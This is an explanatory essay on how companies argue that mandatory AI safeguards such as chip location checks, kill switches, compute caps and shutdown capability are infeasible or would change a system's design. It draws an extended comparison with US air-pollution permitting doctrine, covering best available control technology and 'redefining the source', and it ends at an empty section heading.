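# Technical infeasibility and design-redefinition objections to mandatory AI safeguards

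## What it means to say a safeguard is infeasible or changes the design

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the United States Congress since May 2025, would make companies verify where their exported AI chips are. The chip industry opposes it partly on the ground that the tracking mechanisms may be impossible to build. Companies have long raised similar objections to safety and pollution rules, and courts, agencies and legislatures have developed tests for deciding when those objections should count. A company may claim technical infeasibility, meaning that the required safeguard cannot be built or cannot work on the system in question. Or it may raise a redefinition objection, meaning that the safeguard could be built but would change the system's basic design or purpose, so a rule about controls cannot require it.

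Both objections have appeared in the debate over chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) made the infeasibility claim when it rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, raised the redefinition objection to kill switches, which are built-in controls that would let someone other than the owner disable a chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that hardwiring one would be "something entirely different" from a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the user could not control it. The post compares the result to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This argument assumes that Nvidia could build the switch, so a working prototype would refute the infeasibility claim but not the redefinition objection.

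### The systems and the safeguards

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with software that applies them to an input. Training sets these numbers. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that training a language model begins by having it predict missing words over and over in huge amounts of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further to improve it at certain tasks or to make it refuse certain requests. Running the finished model to get an output is called inference.

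Whether a safeguard is feasible depends heavily on who holds the model's weights. A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, and users reach it over a network, so the developer can inspect inputs and outputs and can shut the model off. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it, and the developer cannot shut those copies off.

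The later discussion covers four safeguards. A hardware interlock is a mechanism in a chip or machine that prevents operation unless some condition is met. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use to train or run a system, usually counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on the kind of numbers models use. A monitoring layer is software that inspects a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and can flag or block them. Shutdown capability is the developer's technical ability to throttle, suspend or stop a model.

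### Four claims inside "it cannot be done"

"Infeasible" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

"Infeasible" can mean physically impossible. A chip with no network connection cannot answer a remote query, whatever the budget, and many data centres run offline. Such a claim, if true, is final, but it usually holds only under a condition that somebody chose. Here the condition is that the check must be done over a network, and an inspector could instead check the chip in person.

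More often the company means that nobody has invented the safeguard yet, or that nobody has shown it working outside a demonstration. Such claims become outdated. Nine months after the chip makers' association called location mechanisms untested, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tool for verifying which chips they hold and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It is now hard to argue that no such tool exists, but the announcement does not settle whether location checks would work against a customer determined to defeat them. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the technology, before its release, as optional software that customers install themselves.

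A safeguard may exist but be incompatible with a particular system. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes some protections as impossible for a developer to guarantee once others have access to the weights, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. That description is fair, but only because the developer chose to publish the weights. A developer that kept the same model on its own servers would not face the problem. It is debatable whether the law should treat the choice to publish as fixed, and here the infeasibility claim begins to overlap with the redefinition objection. A developer that says "we cannot shut this model down, because it is open-weight" wants the regulator to accept openness as part of what the model is.

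Finally, "infeasible" may mean that a safeguard is too expensive or would make the system too slow or unreliable. These are matters of degree, and saying "cannot" obscures this. Whether they count toward feasibility depends on the legal text. The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, for example, treats a pollution control technique as "available" only if an industry could adopt it "under economically and technically viable conditions", so a plant operator can argue that a technique is unavailable because of its price or its engineering. Under a statute that mentions only what is technically possible, the operator would need another legal basis for objecting to the price.

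Opponents sometimes object that a safeguard would be ineffective, which can sound like a claim that it is infeasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable and ineffective at scale, whether or not companies can install them. That may be a very good reason for Congress to reject the bill, but it is a weak excuse for not complying once the bill is law, since a company can install a mechanism even if smugglers evade it. The objection becomes an infeasibility claim only if the rule holds the company responsible for the result.

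### What the redefinition objection depends on

Anyone who claims that a safeguard changes a system's basic design or purpose must first say what that design or purpose was. This is easy for a tool built to screen job applicants but harder for a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues point out that one base model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with hiring decisions, and they conclude that such systems have no shared purpose. The applications share mostly technical features, namely the model's size or the computing power that went into it.

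If a model has no particular purpose, its developer can hardly complain that blocking one dangerous use destroys that purpose. But the developer can reply that generality is the purpose, in which case nearly every restriction affects it. Wang and colleagues were asking what regulators should target, and did not draw this inference about redefinition. Their account of fine-tuning gives the regulator some help, because they treat it as modifying a model that already works rather than creating a new one. On that view, a model trained to refuse certain requests is still the same model.

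Objections that appeal only to a product's design, and not to its purpose, deserve more suspicion. Nvidia's case against the kill switch relies on user control being a design feature, and there are legitimate reasons to want that in a chip. But any company can describe its product so that lacking a safeguard is an essential feature, and a test that accepted such descriptions without question would excuse every company.

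### How the kind of rule changes the argument

The same objection can be strong against one rule and useless against another with the same goal. A design standard prescribes a particular device or method, while a performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the method to the company. A technology-based limit is a performance standard that the regulator bases on what existing technology can achieve. Under the US Clean Water Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency picks a model technology for an industry, taking into account cost, engineering and the age of equipment, and sets a numerical discharge limit based on it. Factories may meet that limit however they like. A technology-forcing rule sets a requirement that current technology does not yet meet, usually with a deadline. A ban may apply whether or not a safe version of the product exists.

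| Kind of rule | "It cannot be done" | "It would not be our system" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design standard | Strong. If the named device fails on this system, the company has no other way to comply. | Strong. The rule fixes part of the product's design. |
| Performance standard | Weaker. The company has to rule out every method. | Weaker. The company can choose a method that leaves the design alone, if there is one. |
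| Technology-based limit | Mostly used up when the regulator set the limit. The company can still argue that its system differs from those the regulator studied. | Often the main dispute, because the limit depends on which systems count as comparable. |
| Technology-forcing rule | "Not yet invented" fails, since the rule assumes it. The company has to show that nobody can meet the deadline. | Weak. The legislature expected products to change. |
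| Ban | No help. If no safe version exists, the company may not sell the product. | Reversed. The company gains by showing that its system is something other than the banned thing. |

The difference between a design standard and a performance standard matters in the chip dispute. The bill requires some mechanism for knowing where chips are and, according to Infobae, would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals that a processor sends when it connects. If that account is right, the point about offline data centres is a poor objection to this bill, though it would be a good one to a rule that required signals. The drawback of this flexibility is that sworn statements are easy to falsify as well as easy to provide.

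Design standards for AI also go out of date, which is another reason to be wary of them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on auditing and incident reporting for the most advanced models, for keeping today's technical safety standards out of the statute. A legislature can also leave some of the detail to regulation and voluntary standards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) takes nine safety practices from a British government paper and considers how specific each requirement should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. Under a layered scheme, a company might accept the result the statute requires but argue that the method in the regulation does not suit its system.

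Some proposals for governing AI include outright bans. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts a proposal by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, for a deal with China that would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, and impose a speed limit on the use of AI to automate AI development. No company could answer the weapons ban by saying that it knows of no safe way to offer the service. A cap on computing power similarly bans training above a set limit. Any developer can comply by training a smaller model, so the dispute is instead about whether that model is still the product the developer wanted to make and whether anyone can measure computing power reliably.

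The table does not cover duties to disclose, and the objections barely apply to them. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53, a state bill on large AI developers, would require developers to disclose whether they can shut down a model under their control. The earlier bill SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability. A developer that cannot shut down its model could violate a rule like SB 1047's, but it would comply with the SB 53 amendments by disclosing that it can't.

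### The forms an excuse can take

Suppose the objection is sound. What it then gets the company depends on where the law has put it.

The most generous arrangement is an exclusion written into the rule, because a company it covers doesn't have to prove that a safeguard is infeasible. The Chip Security Act seems to contain an exclusion that closely matches Nvidia's objection. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read to require features that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches. If the clause survives, the bill's sponsors have conceded the redefinition objection in advance. Exclusions can also depend on the type of product. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) confined the duty to chips and related equipment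 marketed for AI data centres, which would shift the argument from what a chip can do to how its maker advertises it. A legislature can also postpone the difficult requirements. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that put off performance throttling and telemetry until after a feasibility study.

A defence in enforcement is narrower. The duty applies to everyone, but a company that breaches it can escape the penalty by proving its excuse. Britain's Salmon Fishery Act of 1861, an early example, penalised people who let harmful matter flow into rivers unless they could prove in court that they had used "the best practicable means, within a reasonable cost" to make the discharge harmless. Polluters learned only at trial whether their excuse was good enough.

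A waiver, which some statutes call a variance or derogation, settles the question earlier. One company asks an agency for permission to depart from the general rule, which stays in force for its competitors. Waivers suit the claim that a safeguard is incompatible with one unusual system, but they are poorly suited to the claim that nobody has invented the safeguard. If that second claim is true, every company qualifies, and an agency that grants every application effectively repeals the rule.

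The company can also ask a court to strike the rule down for everyone, but its chances depend on who made the rule. An American court can set aside an agency's regulation if the agency exceeded its powers or failed to justify its decision, and a regulation that requires the unachievable is vulnerable to such a challenge. A statute is much harder to overturn. Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes, in discussing legal definitions, that several challenges that might persuade a court to invalidate a regulation would not be available against a statute. If Congress writes a safeguard into law, then, the best time to argue infeasibility is before the vote. The chip makers' statement of March 2026 is such an argument to legislators, and it would need much more engineering evidence to serve as a defence in court.

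### An analogy with air pollution law

American air pollution law has dealt with both objections for decades. Under the Clean Air Act, a large new plant in an area with acceptable air must meet an emissions limit that reflects the best available control technology (BACT), which the permitting authority determines case by case. Under a companion doctrine, the authority need not consider options that would "redefine the source", meaning those that would fundamentally redesign the plant the applicant proposed. These doctrines are a useful analogy for AI, but they govern permits for plants that emit pollutants and do not bind anyone who writes or enforces AI rules.

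No AI statute appears to adopt the BACT test by name. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in 2026 by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington non-profit that favours stricter rules, offers indirect support for this. It acknowledges that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models), but finds that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. ARI has an interest in finding this gap because it is promoting its own bill. Still, if the law does not require adequate safeguards, it is unlikely to require the best available ones.

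ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes the closest thing to a technology-based limit for AI. A federal regulator would set safety standards that reflect best practice, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never lower them. A developer could not easily claim that a safeguard was impossible if a competitor already used it. The developer would have to argue that its own system was different, as plant owners have argued to permitting authorities under the Clean Air Act.

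## How air pollution law decides whether a control is feasible

A plant owner who claims that its plant is different has to fit the claim to the wording of a statute. To get a permit for a large new plant, a company must go through a public hearing, show that the plant will not push pollution above several ceilings, and meet the best available control technology (BACT) requirement for each regulated pollutant, according to Stensvaag's *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (2008). A state agency usually issues the permit, according to Columbia Law School's *PSD and Title V Permitting for Stationary GHG Sources*.

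### What the statute asks for

Section 7479(3) of the U.S. Code's Title 42, *The Public Health and Welfare*, defines BACT, despite its name, as "an emission limitation". The permit sets a number, such as pounds of nitrogen oxides per hour, and the technology serves mainly as evidence that the plant can meet it. In the terms of the previous section, BACT is a technology-based limit.

The limit must reflect "the maximum degree of reduction of each pollutant" that the authority finds "achievable for such facility". The first phrase makes the strictest control the starting point, even if most plants use something weaker. The second allows the company to argue that a control that works well elsewhere is not achievable at its proposed plant. The company can also rely on the words "such facility" to argue that the control would turn its plant into some other facility. This is the redefinition objection,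 which has its own line of cases.

The authority decides case by case and must weigh the control's energy use, environmental side effects and cost. A company can therefore object that a control is too expensive without claiming that it is impossible.

The plant has to reach the limit through "production processes and available methods, systems, and techniques", including cleaner fuels and better combustion. So the authority can consider how the plant makes its product as well as devices added to its smokestack. Congress added "clean fuels" to the statutory definition in 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) parallel regulatory definition, in eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, still lacked those words as of July 2026. The statute prevails where the two differ.

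Finally, BACT can never be looser than the national emission standards that already apply to that kind of plant, even if the company proves that every stricter control is infeasible.

### The five steps

The statute does not specify how the authority should find the maximum achievable reduction. In the 1980s an EPA task force concluded that many BACT analyses were inadequate. In 1986 it considered two remedies, according to a background memo that EPA (2015) posted online. EPA could oversee use of the existing "bottom-up" method better, or it could switch to a "top-down" method that would itself push applicants towards what the statute required. EPA switched to the top-down method in December 1987.

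EPA (1990) explained the top-down method in a draft workshop manual. The agency never finalised it, and it is guidance rather than binding regulation, but permit writers rely on it all the same. Michigan DEQ's *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis*, for example, refers applicants to the draft for further guidance. The method has five steps:

1. List every control with a practical potential for use on the equipment in question.
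2. Remove the ones that are technically infeasible.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they remove.
4. Starting from the top, weigh each control's energy, environmental and economic effects, and move down a rank only if those effects justify rejecting it.
5. Select the most effective control that remains.

The first list is meant to be long. It includes controls from other industries with similar exhaust gases and controls in full-scale use abroad. In one of EPA's examples, a company wants to coat resistors, a kind of electronic component, and has to limit the solvent vapour that escapes. Water-based coatings go on the list although nobody has used them for anything similar. Counting combinations of techniques, the company has eight options to consider.

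Because the analysis works from the top down, the company has to justify each step to a less strict control. If its explanation is poor, the permit defaults to the strictest control it failed to rule out. If the analysis began with an ordinary control, somebody would instead have to justify each improvement.

### What counts as technically feasible

At the second step, a company can claim that a control is infeasible. The easy case is a control that other companies have installed and run successfully on the same type of plant. EPA calls it "demonstrated" and presumes it feasible. The company can still object, but only by documenting circumstances specific to its own plant.

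Any other control has to be both available and applicable. "Available" means roughly that the company can buy it. EPA describes a control's development from concept through patenting, laboratory tests, pilot tests and commercial demonstration to sales, and considers it available once it reaches the licensing and commercial sales stage. A control still in pilot tests does not qualify, because EPA does not expect an applicant to wait for research or run long trials of its own. A company may, however, volunteer to use an experimental control under a special waiver. Excluding controls that are still in development is a large concession to industry, and it distinguishes BACT from technology-forcing rules.

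"Applicable" means a company could reasonably install and operate the control on this type of plant. If someone has used it on a similar plant, or is about to, EPA presumes it is applicable. Otherwise, engineers compare the plant's exhaust gas with the gas the control already handles elsewhere. The reviewing authority may presume feasibility from that comparison alone, unless the company identifies a difference that affects how the control works.

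EPA also distinguishes firmly between technical difficulty and expense. If money would solve the problem, the control is technically feasible, and the company must wait until step four to object to the cost. A company also can't rule out a control just because it would require physical changes to the plant. These rules prevent a company from presenting a high cost as an impossibility, which matters because a cost can be compared with what other plants have paid.

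Some of EPA's examples don't fit the rule neatly. In one, a utility would run a gas turbine only at times of peak demand. A heat recovery unit would have cooled the exhaust and made one of the pollution controls cheaper, but EPA treats the unit as technically infeasible because it starts too slowly for a turbine that has to respond at once. Although the unit could be built and would work, it doesn't suit the job the utility chose for the turbine. The finding of technical infeasibility therefore depends on the plant's purpose as well as on engineering.

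A sound objection can quickly become outdated. In another example, a company planning to burn oil in its turbines rules out selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides with a catalyst, because sulphur in the fuel would ruin the catalyst. EPA accepts this argument but adds in a footnote that better catalysts have since made SCR feasible with oil.

### Who has to prove it

The company has to document that a control is infeasible, and the authority decides whether to accept the claim. EPA's background memo traces this burden to a dispute over a waste incinerator's permit, in which the head of EPA held that an applicant who wants a less efficient control must demonstrate "significant technical defects" or substantial local costs or other local factors. Under the manual, the company must show infeasibility using data or physical, chemical and engineering principles. It cannot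 do so just by showing that no vendor will guarantee the control, though a vendor's guarantee would not prove that the control works either.

Putting the burden on the company makes sense because the company knows its plant best, but it also leaves the authority dependent on the company's figures. Stensvaag quotes a 1993 *New York Times* report on Louisiana-Pacific, a wood-panel maker that avoided the permit process altogether by understating its emissions. Georgia officials found one of its plants emitting 1,500 tons of organic chemicals a year, more than six times what the company had predicted. They noticed because a competitor, International Paper, had applied to build a similar plant and reported its expected pollution accurately. Louisiana-Pacific paid an $11.1 million penalty, but its plant had opened a year before International Paper's.

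### Whether an earlier permit is proof

EPA usually presumes that a control or limit is feasible if another project's permit requires it, even if a company claims otherwise. The presumption can fail if the other project was cancelled, or if every plant operating under that limit has been physically unable to meet it.

Texas gives earlier permits less weight. Its environmental commission approved a liquefied natural gas plant at Port Arthur without certain emission limits that it had previously imposed on another such plant. A local group, the Port Arthur Community Action Network, challenged the decision in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. Judge Graves (2025) described the dispute as being about whether BACT under Texas law covers controls that the commission has permitted but that do not yet operate. The Texas definition requires a control that "has proven to be operational"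 through "experience and research". The Fifth Circuit asked the Texas Supreme Court whether this meant a control already operating under a Texas permit or one that the commission thought capable of operating in the future.

In *Port Arthur Community Action Network v. Texas Commission on Environmental Quality* (February 2025), Chief Justice Blacklock concluded that a control needs no earlier Texas permit, since it may have been proven elsewhere. But a prediction that it will work is not enough, because "has proven" refers to proof that already exists, and proof through experience means operation in the real world. An earlier permit may be relevant evidence, though it will often be of limited use if nobody has built the plant it covers.

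Blacklock's second reason was that Texas law obliges the commission to grant a permit if a plant will use "at least" BACT and meets other conditions, so a company may offer to do more. By approving that offer, the commission finds only that the company has done enough, and its competitors do not have to match it. The Fifth Circuit applied this answer in August 2025 and upheld the permit, as Beveridge & Diamond's *A Fifth Circuit Case on BACT Reflects Trend in Citizen Opposition* (2025) explains.

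The ruling interprets Texas law only. A law firm's blog post by jmaiden (2025), *Texas Supreme Court holds BACT not forward-looking*, contrasts it with a suggestion from EPA's regional office that an earlier permit for a similar plant does establish BACT. The "at least" argument may not apply under federal law either, because the federal statute instead makes the plant "subject to" BACT. The requirement of real-world proof is easier to defend because it protects a company from being held to a competitor's optimistic promise. But the standard rises only after somebody has built and run the better control, and no applicant in Texas has to be the first to do so.

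### When cost decides

Most of the hard arguments in step four are about money, and there are two ways to measure it. Suppose a company has to choose between control A and control B:

| Control | Tons removed per year | Annual cost | Average cost per ton | Incremental cost per ton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | $1.8 million | $2,000 | – |
| B | 950 | $2.8 million | $2,947 | $20,000 |

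A control's average cost is its annual cost divided by the tons it removes compared with having no control. The incremental cost of choosing one control over another is the difference in their annual costs divided by the difference in tons removed. B costs $1 million more than A and removes 50 more tons, so its incremental cost is $20,000 per ton.

Now suppose that similar plants have recently paid up to $4,000 a ton. B's average cost is well within the normal range, so by that measure the company should install it. But with the same plant and the same controls, the company can use incremental cost to argue for A, because the last 50 tons cost five times what anyone else has paid per ton.

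EPA wants to see both average and incremental cost, but it warns that undue attention to incremental cost can make a control look unreasonable when its average cost is normal. It also says that incremental cost alone cannot justify choosing one option over another when both are on the "least-cost envelope", where each option is the cheapest way to get its level of reduction.

The arithmetic supports this caution. EPA says these cost estimates are usually accurate to within 20 to 30 percent. If B costs 20 percent less than estimated, its average cost falls by the same 20 percent, to about $2,360 a ton, but its incremental cost falls from $20,000 to $8,800 a ton. The incremental figure also depends on which other controls are on the list. If the list includes a control C that removes 940 tons for $2 million, moving from C to B removes 10 more tons for $800,000, or $80,000 a ton, although B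 itself hasn't changed. A company that wants to avoid B therefore has a good reason to include C. Still, incremental cost is a fair consideration because it shows how much extra reduction the extra money buys, and an agency that ignored it could end up requiring companies to remove the last few tons at very high cost.

EPA treats the cost of BACT as an ordinary cost of doing business, so a company's ability to pay carries limited weight. The agency compares the cost per ton of pollution removed with what similar plants have paid. To avoid a control that others have bought, a company normally has to show that something makes its own costs unusual. For example, a plant in a desert might have to bring in water from far away to run a scrubber, which cleans exhaust gas with liquid. Even then, the authority can ask whether the scrubber would be affordable at a lower setting, such as 90 or 95 percent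 removal instead of 98.

EPA gives two turbine examples with invented figures, and selective catalytic reduction (SCR) is rejected only in the first. In that example, a peak-demand turbine runs 1,000 hours a year. Adding SCR to steam injection, a simpler control, brings the average cost to $6,600 a ton and the incremental cost to $56,200. SCR would remove only 20 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year and might release 20 tons of ammonia, which is toxic, and the permitting authority agrees to drop it. In the second example, two turbines run 5,000 hours a year and have heat recovery units. The average cost with SCR is $2,531 a ton and the incremental cost is $12,200, and EPA sees no persuasive economic case against SCR.

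A company can therefore make a control look uneconomic by promising to run its plant less. EPA says that if low operating hours decide the outcome of the analysis, the permit should include an enforceable limit on those hours. If the company refuses the limit, the permitting authority should calculate the costs using the plant's worst-case emissions.

Cost arguments carry little weight where the air already fails a national standard. New plants there must meet the "lowest achievable emission rate", which the authority does not weigh against cost as it would under BACT. This rate is the stricter of two limits: the strictest in any state's plan for that kind of plant, unless the owner shows that it is unachievable, and the strictest that such a plant has achieved in practice. Controls that companies install to meet this rate must also go on the BACT list, where they usually rank first.

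### When nobody can measure the result

A company might accept that a control works but object that nobody can measure the emissions well enough to enforce a numerical limit. This could happen with dust blowing off an open coal pile. Under EPA's regulation, 40 CFR 52.21(b)(12), if technical or economic limits on measurement make a numerical standard infeasible, the authority may instead prescribe a design, a piece of equipment, a work practice or an operating rule. For the coal pile, that might be a requirement to keep it wet. The substitute must state, as far as possible, what reduction it should achieve, and it must allow other means of compliance that achieve equivalent results.

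So a company that succeeds with a measurement objection is still regulated, but by a different kind of rule. It may even be worse off, because a numerical limit would have left it more freedom to choose its own method. A company would be unwise to raise the objection without first asking what the authority would prescribe instead.

### Who has the last word

State agencies make most BACT decisions, and a state may be reluctant to burden a large local employer. In *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. EPA* (2004), the Supreme Court considered how far EPA can intervene. Teck Cominco Alaska wanted to add a generator at a zinc mine. The state's own technical report identified SCR as the best control technology, yet the state accepted a different technique, "Low NOx". The state defended its choice in a second report but conceded that it could not judge how SCR would affect the mine's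 profitability without cost data from the company. EPA then issued orders barring the state from granting the permit unless it documented why SCR was not BACT.

The Court sided with EPA by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion held that EPA may block construction when a state's BACT decision is unreasonable. The Court reviewed EPA's orders under the ordinary "arbitrary or capricious" standard for agency action and upheld them, despite finding that EPA had explained itself with "less than ideal clarity". Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that Alaska had followed every required procedure and that EPA simply disagreed with a judgment that the law left to the state.

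The dissent has a point, because any agency that can reject unreasonable decisions will be tempted to call a decision it dislikes unreasonable. But Alaska's decision was easy to challenge, because the state rejected the control it had ranked best without the cost data needed to justify doing so. A company that withholds its cost figures may still persuade a friendly state regulator, but then lose the permit when EPA asks for the reasons.

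## When a control would redefine the source

Some controls would require the company to build a noticeably different plant. For example, a utility planning to burn coal could burn natural gas instead. Under the doctrine of redefining the source, a permitting authority can leave such an option off the list that begins the five-step BACT analysis. Nobody then has to work out how much pollution the option would remove or what it would cost, whereas a company that objects to a control's price has to produce figures.

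No single text sets out the doctrine. *Defining and Redefining the “Source” for the PSD BACT Analysis* (Doster, 2010) is a summary that an EPA lawyer compiled for a working group from the Clean Air Act, EPA's regulations, court decisions and the agency's own statements. Most of the detail comes from disputes over individual permits, and the outcomes aren't all consistent.

### An incinerator in New Jersey

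In November 1988 Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, ruled on two challenges to a permit for a waste incinerator. His order, *Pennsauken County, New Jersey Resource Recovery Facility*, is an early statement of the doctrine. The Township of Cinnaminson and others complained that the state had not properly considered thermal de-NOx, which reduces nitrogen oxides by injecting a chemical such as ammonia into the hot exhaust gas. Robert Filipczak opposed the incinerator itself and proposed that existing power plants burn a mixture of 20 percent fuel made from refuse and 80 percent coal instead.

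Cinnaminson won. New Jersey had argued that thermal de-NOx was not yet "available" because only one American facility used it, and that facility had been running for just a year. Thomas replied that availability depended on whether the technology could be used in practice, and that a working facility was strong evidence that it could. The applicant had also put the cost at $1,300 to $1,500 per ton of nitrogen oxides without trying to show that this was unusually high. Thomas sent the permit back for a better analysis, but the state could reissue it unchanged if the data supported its original choice.

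Filipczak lost because Thomas held that a permit's conditions apply to "the source as the applicant has defined it". An authority can tell an incinerator's owner how to control emissions, but it can't use the conditions to replace the incinerator with something else. Thomas accepted, however, that the conditions might have "a profound effect on the viability" of the project. So to win a redefinition argument, a company has to show that a control would require it to build something else, not just that the control would ruin its business plan.

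It can be unclear whether a measure would redefine the source. For example, sorting a city's rubbish before burning it changes what goes into the furnace without changing the furnace itself. Washington State's environmental agency refused to consider such sorting in the BACT analysis for an incinerator in Spokane, and EPA declined to review the state's decisions in 1989 and 1990. According to a later EPA memo, a 1992 order about an incinerator at the Brooklyn Navy Yard largely superseded the Spokane decisions on this point.

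### What the plant is for

Thomas let the applicant define the plant, but he did not explain how much of a proposal counts as its definition. If every detail did, no authority could ever require a change. In 2006 the Environmental Appeals Board, the panel within EPA that hears permit appeals, applied a fuller test in a dispute over Prairie State, a 1,500-megawatt coal plant that a company wanted to build in southern Illinois. The test works roughly as follows:

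1. The authority starts with the applicant's own account of the plant's basic purpose.
2. It works out which parts of the design are inherent in that purpose, and normally leaves those alone.
3. It works out which parts could change, so as to reduce emissions, without defeating the purpose. Those changes belong on the list of possible controls.

The applicant's account is not final, and the authority must take a "hard look" at it. The applicant needs reasons for its purpose and basic design that are independent of the air permit. Otherwise a company could avoid installing a scrubber by stating that its purpose was to run a plant without one. Evidence from outside the application can help. For example, a company that bought a coal seam years before it applied has a better claim to have designed its plant around that coal than one that first mentioned the seam after somebody suggested a cleaner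 fuel.

The hard look is better at detecting bad faith than ordinary self-interest. A company may choose a dirty fuel because it is cheap, which is a genuine business reason unrelated to the permit. If the authority accepts that reason, the choice of fuel can become part of the plant's purpose, and the authority never compares its cost with that of a cleaner fuel.

### A plant beside its coal mine

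Prairie State's owner chose the plant's site because it had a coal seam. A conveyor belt a little over half a mile long would carry the coal to the plant. The seam held about 240 million tons, enough for 30 years, but the coal was high in sulphur. Environmentalists wanted the permitting authority to consider low-sulphur coal from mines more than a thousand miles away.

The Board rejected this because low-sulphur coal would have to come from somewhere other than the mine next door. In the Board's view, considering such coal would require the company to "redefine the fundamental purpose or basic design of its proposed Facility". The Sierra Club and other petitioners took the case to the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit and lost again.

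Posner (2007), in *Sierra Club v. EPA*, began with the statute's phrase "clean fuels". Nuclear fuel is clean, so if every clean fuel had to be considered, an authority could make a coal company consider a nuclear plant, and could go on to ask about damming the Mississippi or putting up wind turbines. Opponents could always propose another option, and applying for a permit would become "a Sisyphean labor". The petitioners agreed that the nuclear plant went too far, but they never offered a principle that would exclude it and still include coal from a distant source.

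That left the question of where control ends and redesign begins. Posner approached it by comparing three plants:

- One has a contract to buy high-sulphur coal from a distant mine. It could switch to low-sulphur coal with no more adjustment than such a switch always needs. This is a control, because otherwise the words "clean fuels" would have no effect.
- Another burns coal, and somebody wants it to run on nuclear fuel. Its owner would have to redesign it from the ground up, so this is not a control.
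- Prairie State falls in between. It could burn the distant coal, but its conveyor belt would be useless, and the company would have to add a rail spur and equipment for unloading trains.

He concluded that the difference between Prairie State and the nuclear example was "one of degree". Deciding where a plant fell on that scale took technical judgment, which he left to EPA.

Oddly, if two companies installed identical boilers, only the one that bought its coal from far away would have to consider cleaner coal. The company that had tied itself most closely to a dirty fuel would be exempt. Posner answered that Prairie State's exemption depended on where the coal came from, not on its sulphur content. Burning low-sulphur coal would not require a redesign, he wrote, but receiving it from a distant mine would. This makes a lot depend on whether the coal arrives by conveyor belt or by rail. Still,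 the plant would use about 8 million tons of coal a year, or some 22,000 tons a day, so the railway equipment would have been a large addition.

The decision is weaker support for other companies than it may look. Posner called the case borderline and said the Board's "scantiness" of discussion about the line between control and redesign made the court hesitate. Some of the Board's language seemed to confuse burning cleaner coal with moving the plant away from its mine, and he relied on a single clause to conclude that the Board had distinguished the two. The petitioners' brief contained nothing about plants built beside mines. Instead, they argued that clean fuel had to be considered for any plant that could burn it after some redesign. Engineering evidence about rail delivery would have given the court more to consider.

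The law on deference has also changed. Posner relied partly on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Court overruled it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court considering the question afresh would have to decide for itself whether "control technology" excludes redesign, although *Loper Bright* did not by itself undo earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*. Posner's reluctance to second-guess EPA about this particular plant has stronger legal support, because it came from the "arbitrary or capricious" standard of the Alaska mine case, which courts still use.

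### How narrowly a company can state its purpose

Much depends on how specific a purpose the authority accepts. Suppose a company wants to build a coal plant beside a mine, and its opponents suggest three cleaner options: low-sulphur coal delivered by rail; integrated gasification combined cycle (IGCC), in which the plant turns coal into a gas, cleans it and burns it in a turbine; and natural gas. The table shows which options would remain if the authority accepted the company's stated purpose without question.

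| The company's stated purpose | Low-sulphur coal by rail | Gasifying the coal (IGCC) | Natural gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generate electricity | Considered | Considered | Considered |
| Generate electricity from coal | Considered | Considered | Excluded |
| Generate electricity from the seam next door | Excluded | Considered | Excluded |
| Burn coal from the seam next door in a conventional boiler | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

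The company would be building the same plant in every row, and each statement of its purpose would be true. The company prefers the bottom row, and its opponents prefer the top one. The Board's test is to look for the basic purpose, which should rule out the bottom row in most cases, because few companies want a particular kind of boiler except as a way to make electricity cheaply and reliably. The test is less helpful for choosing between the two middle rows. In *Prairie State* the Board chose the narrower one, partly because the coal seam would last for the plant's expected life.

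A broad purpose can also be unreasonable. Under the purpose in the top row, a permit for any power plant would require a study of every way to generate electricity, which Posner wanted to avoid.

### Disputes over gasification and natural gas

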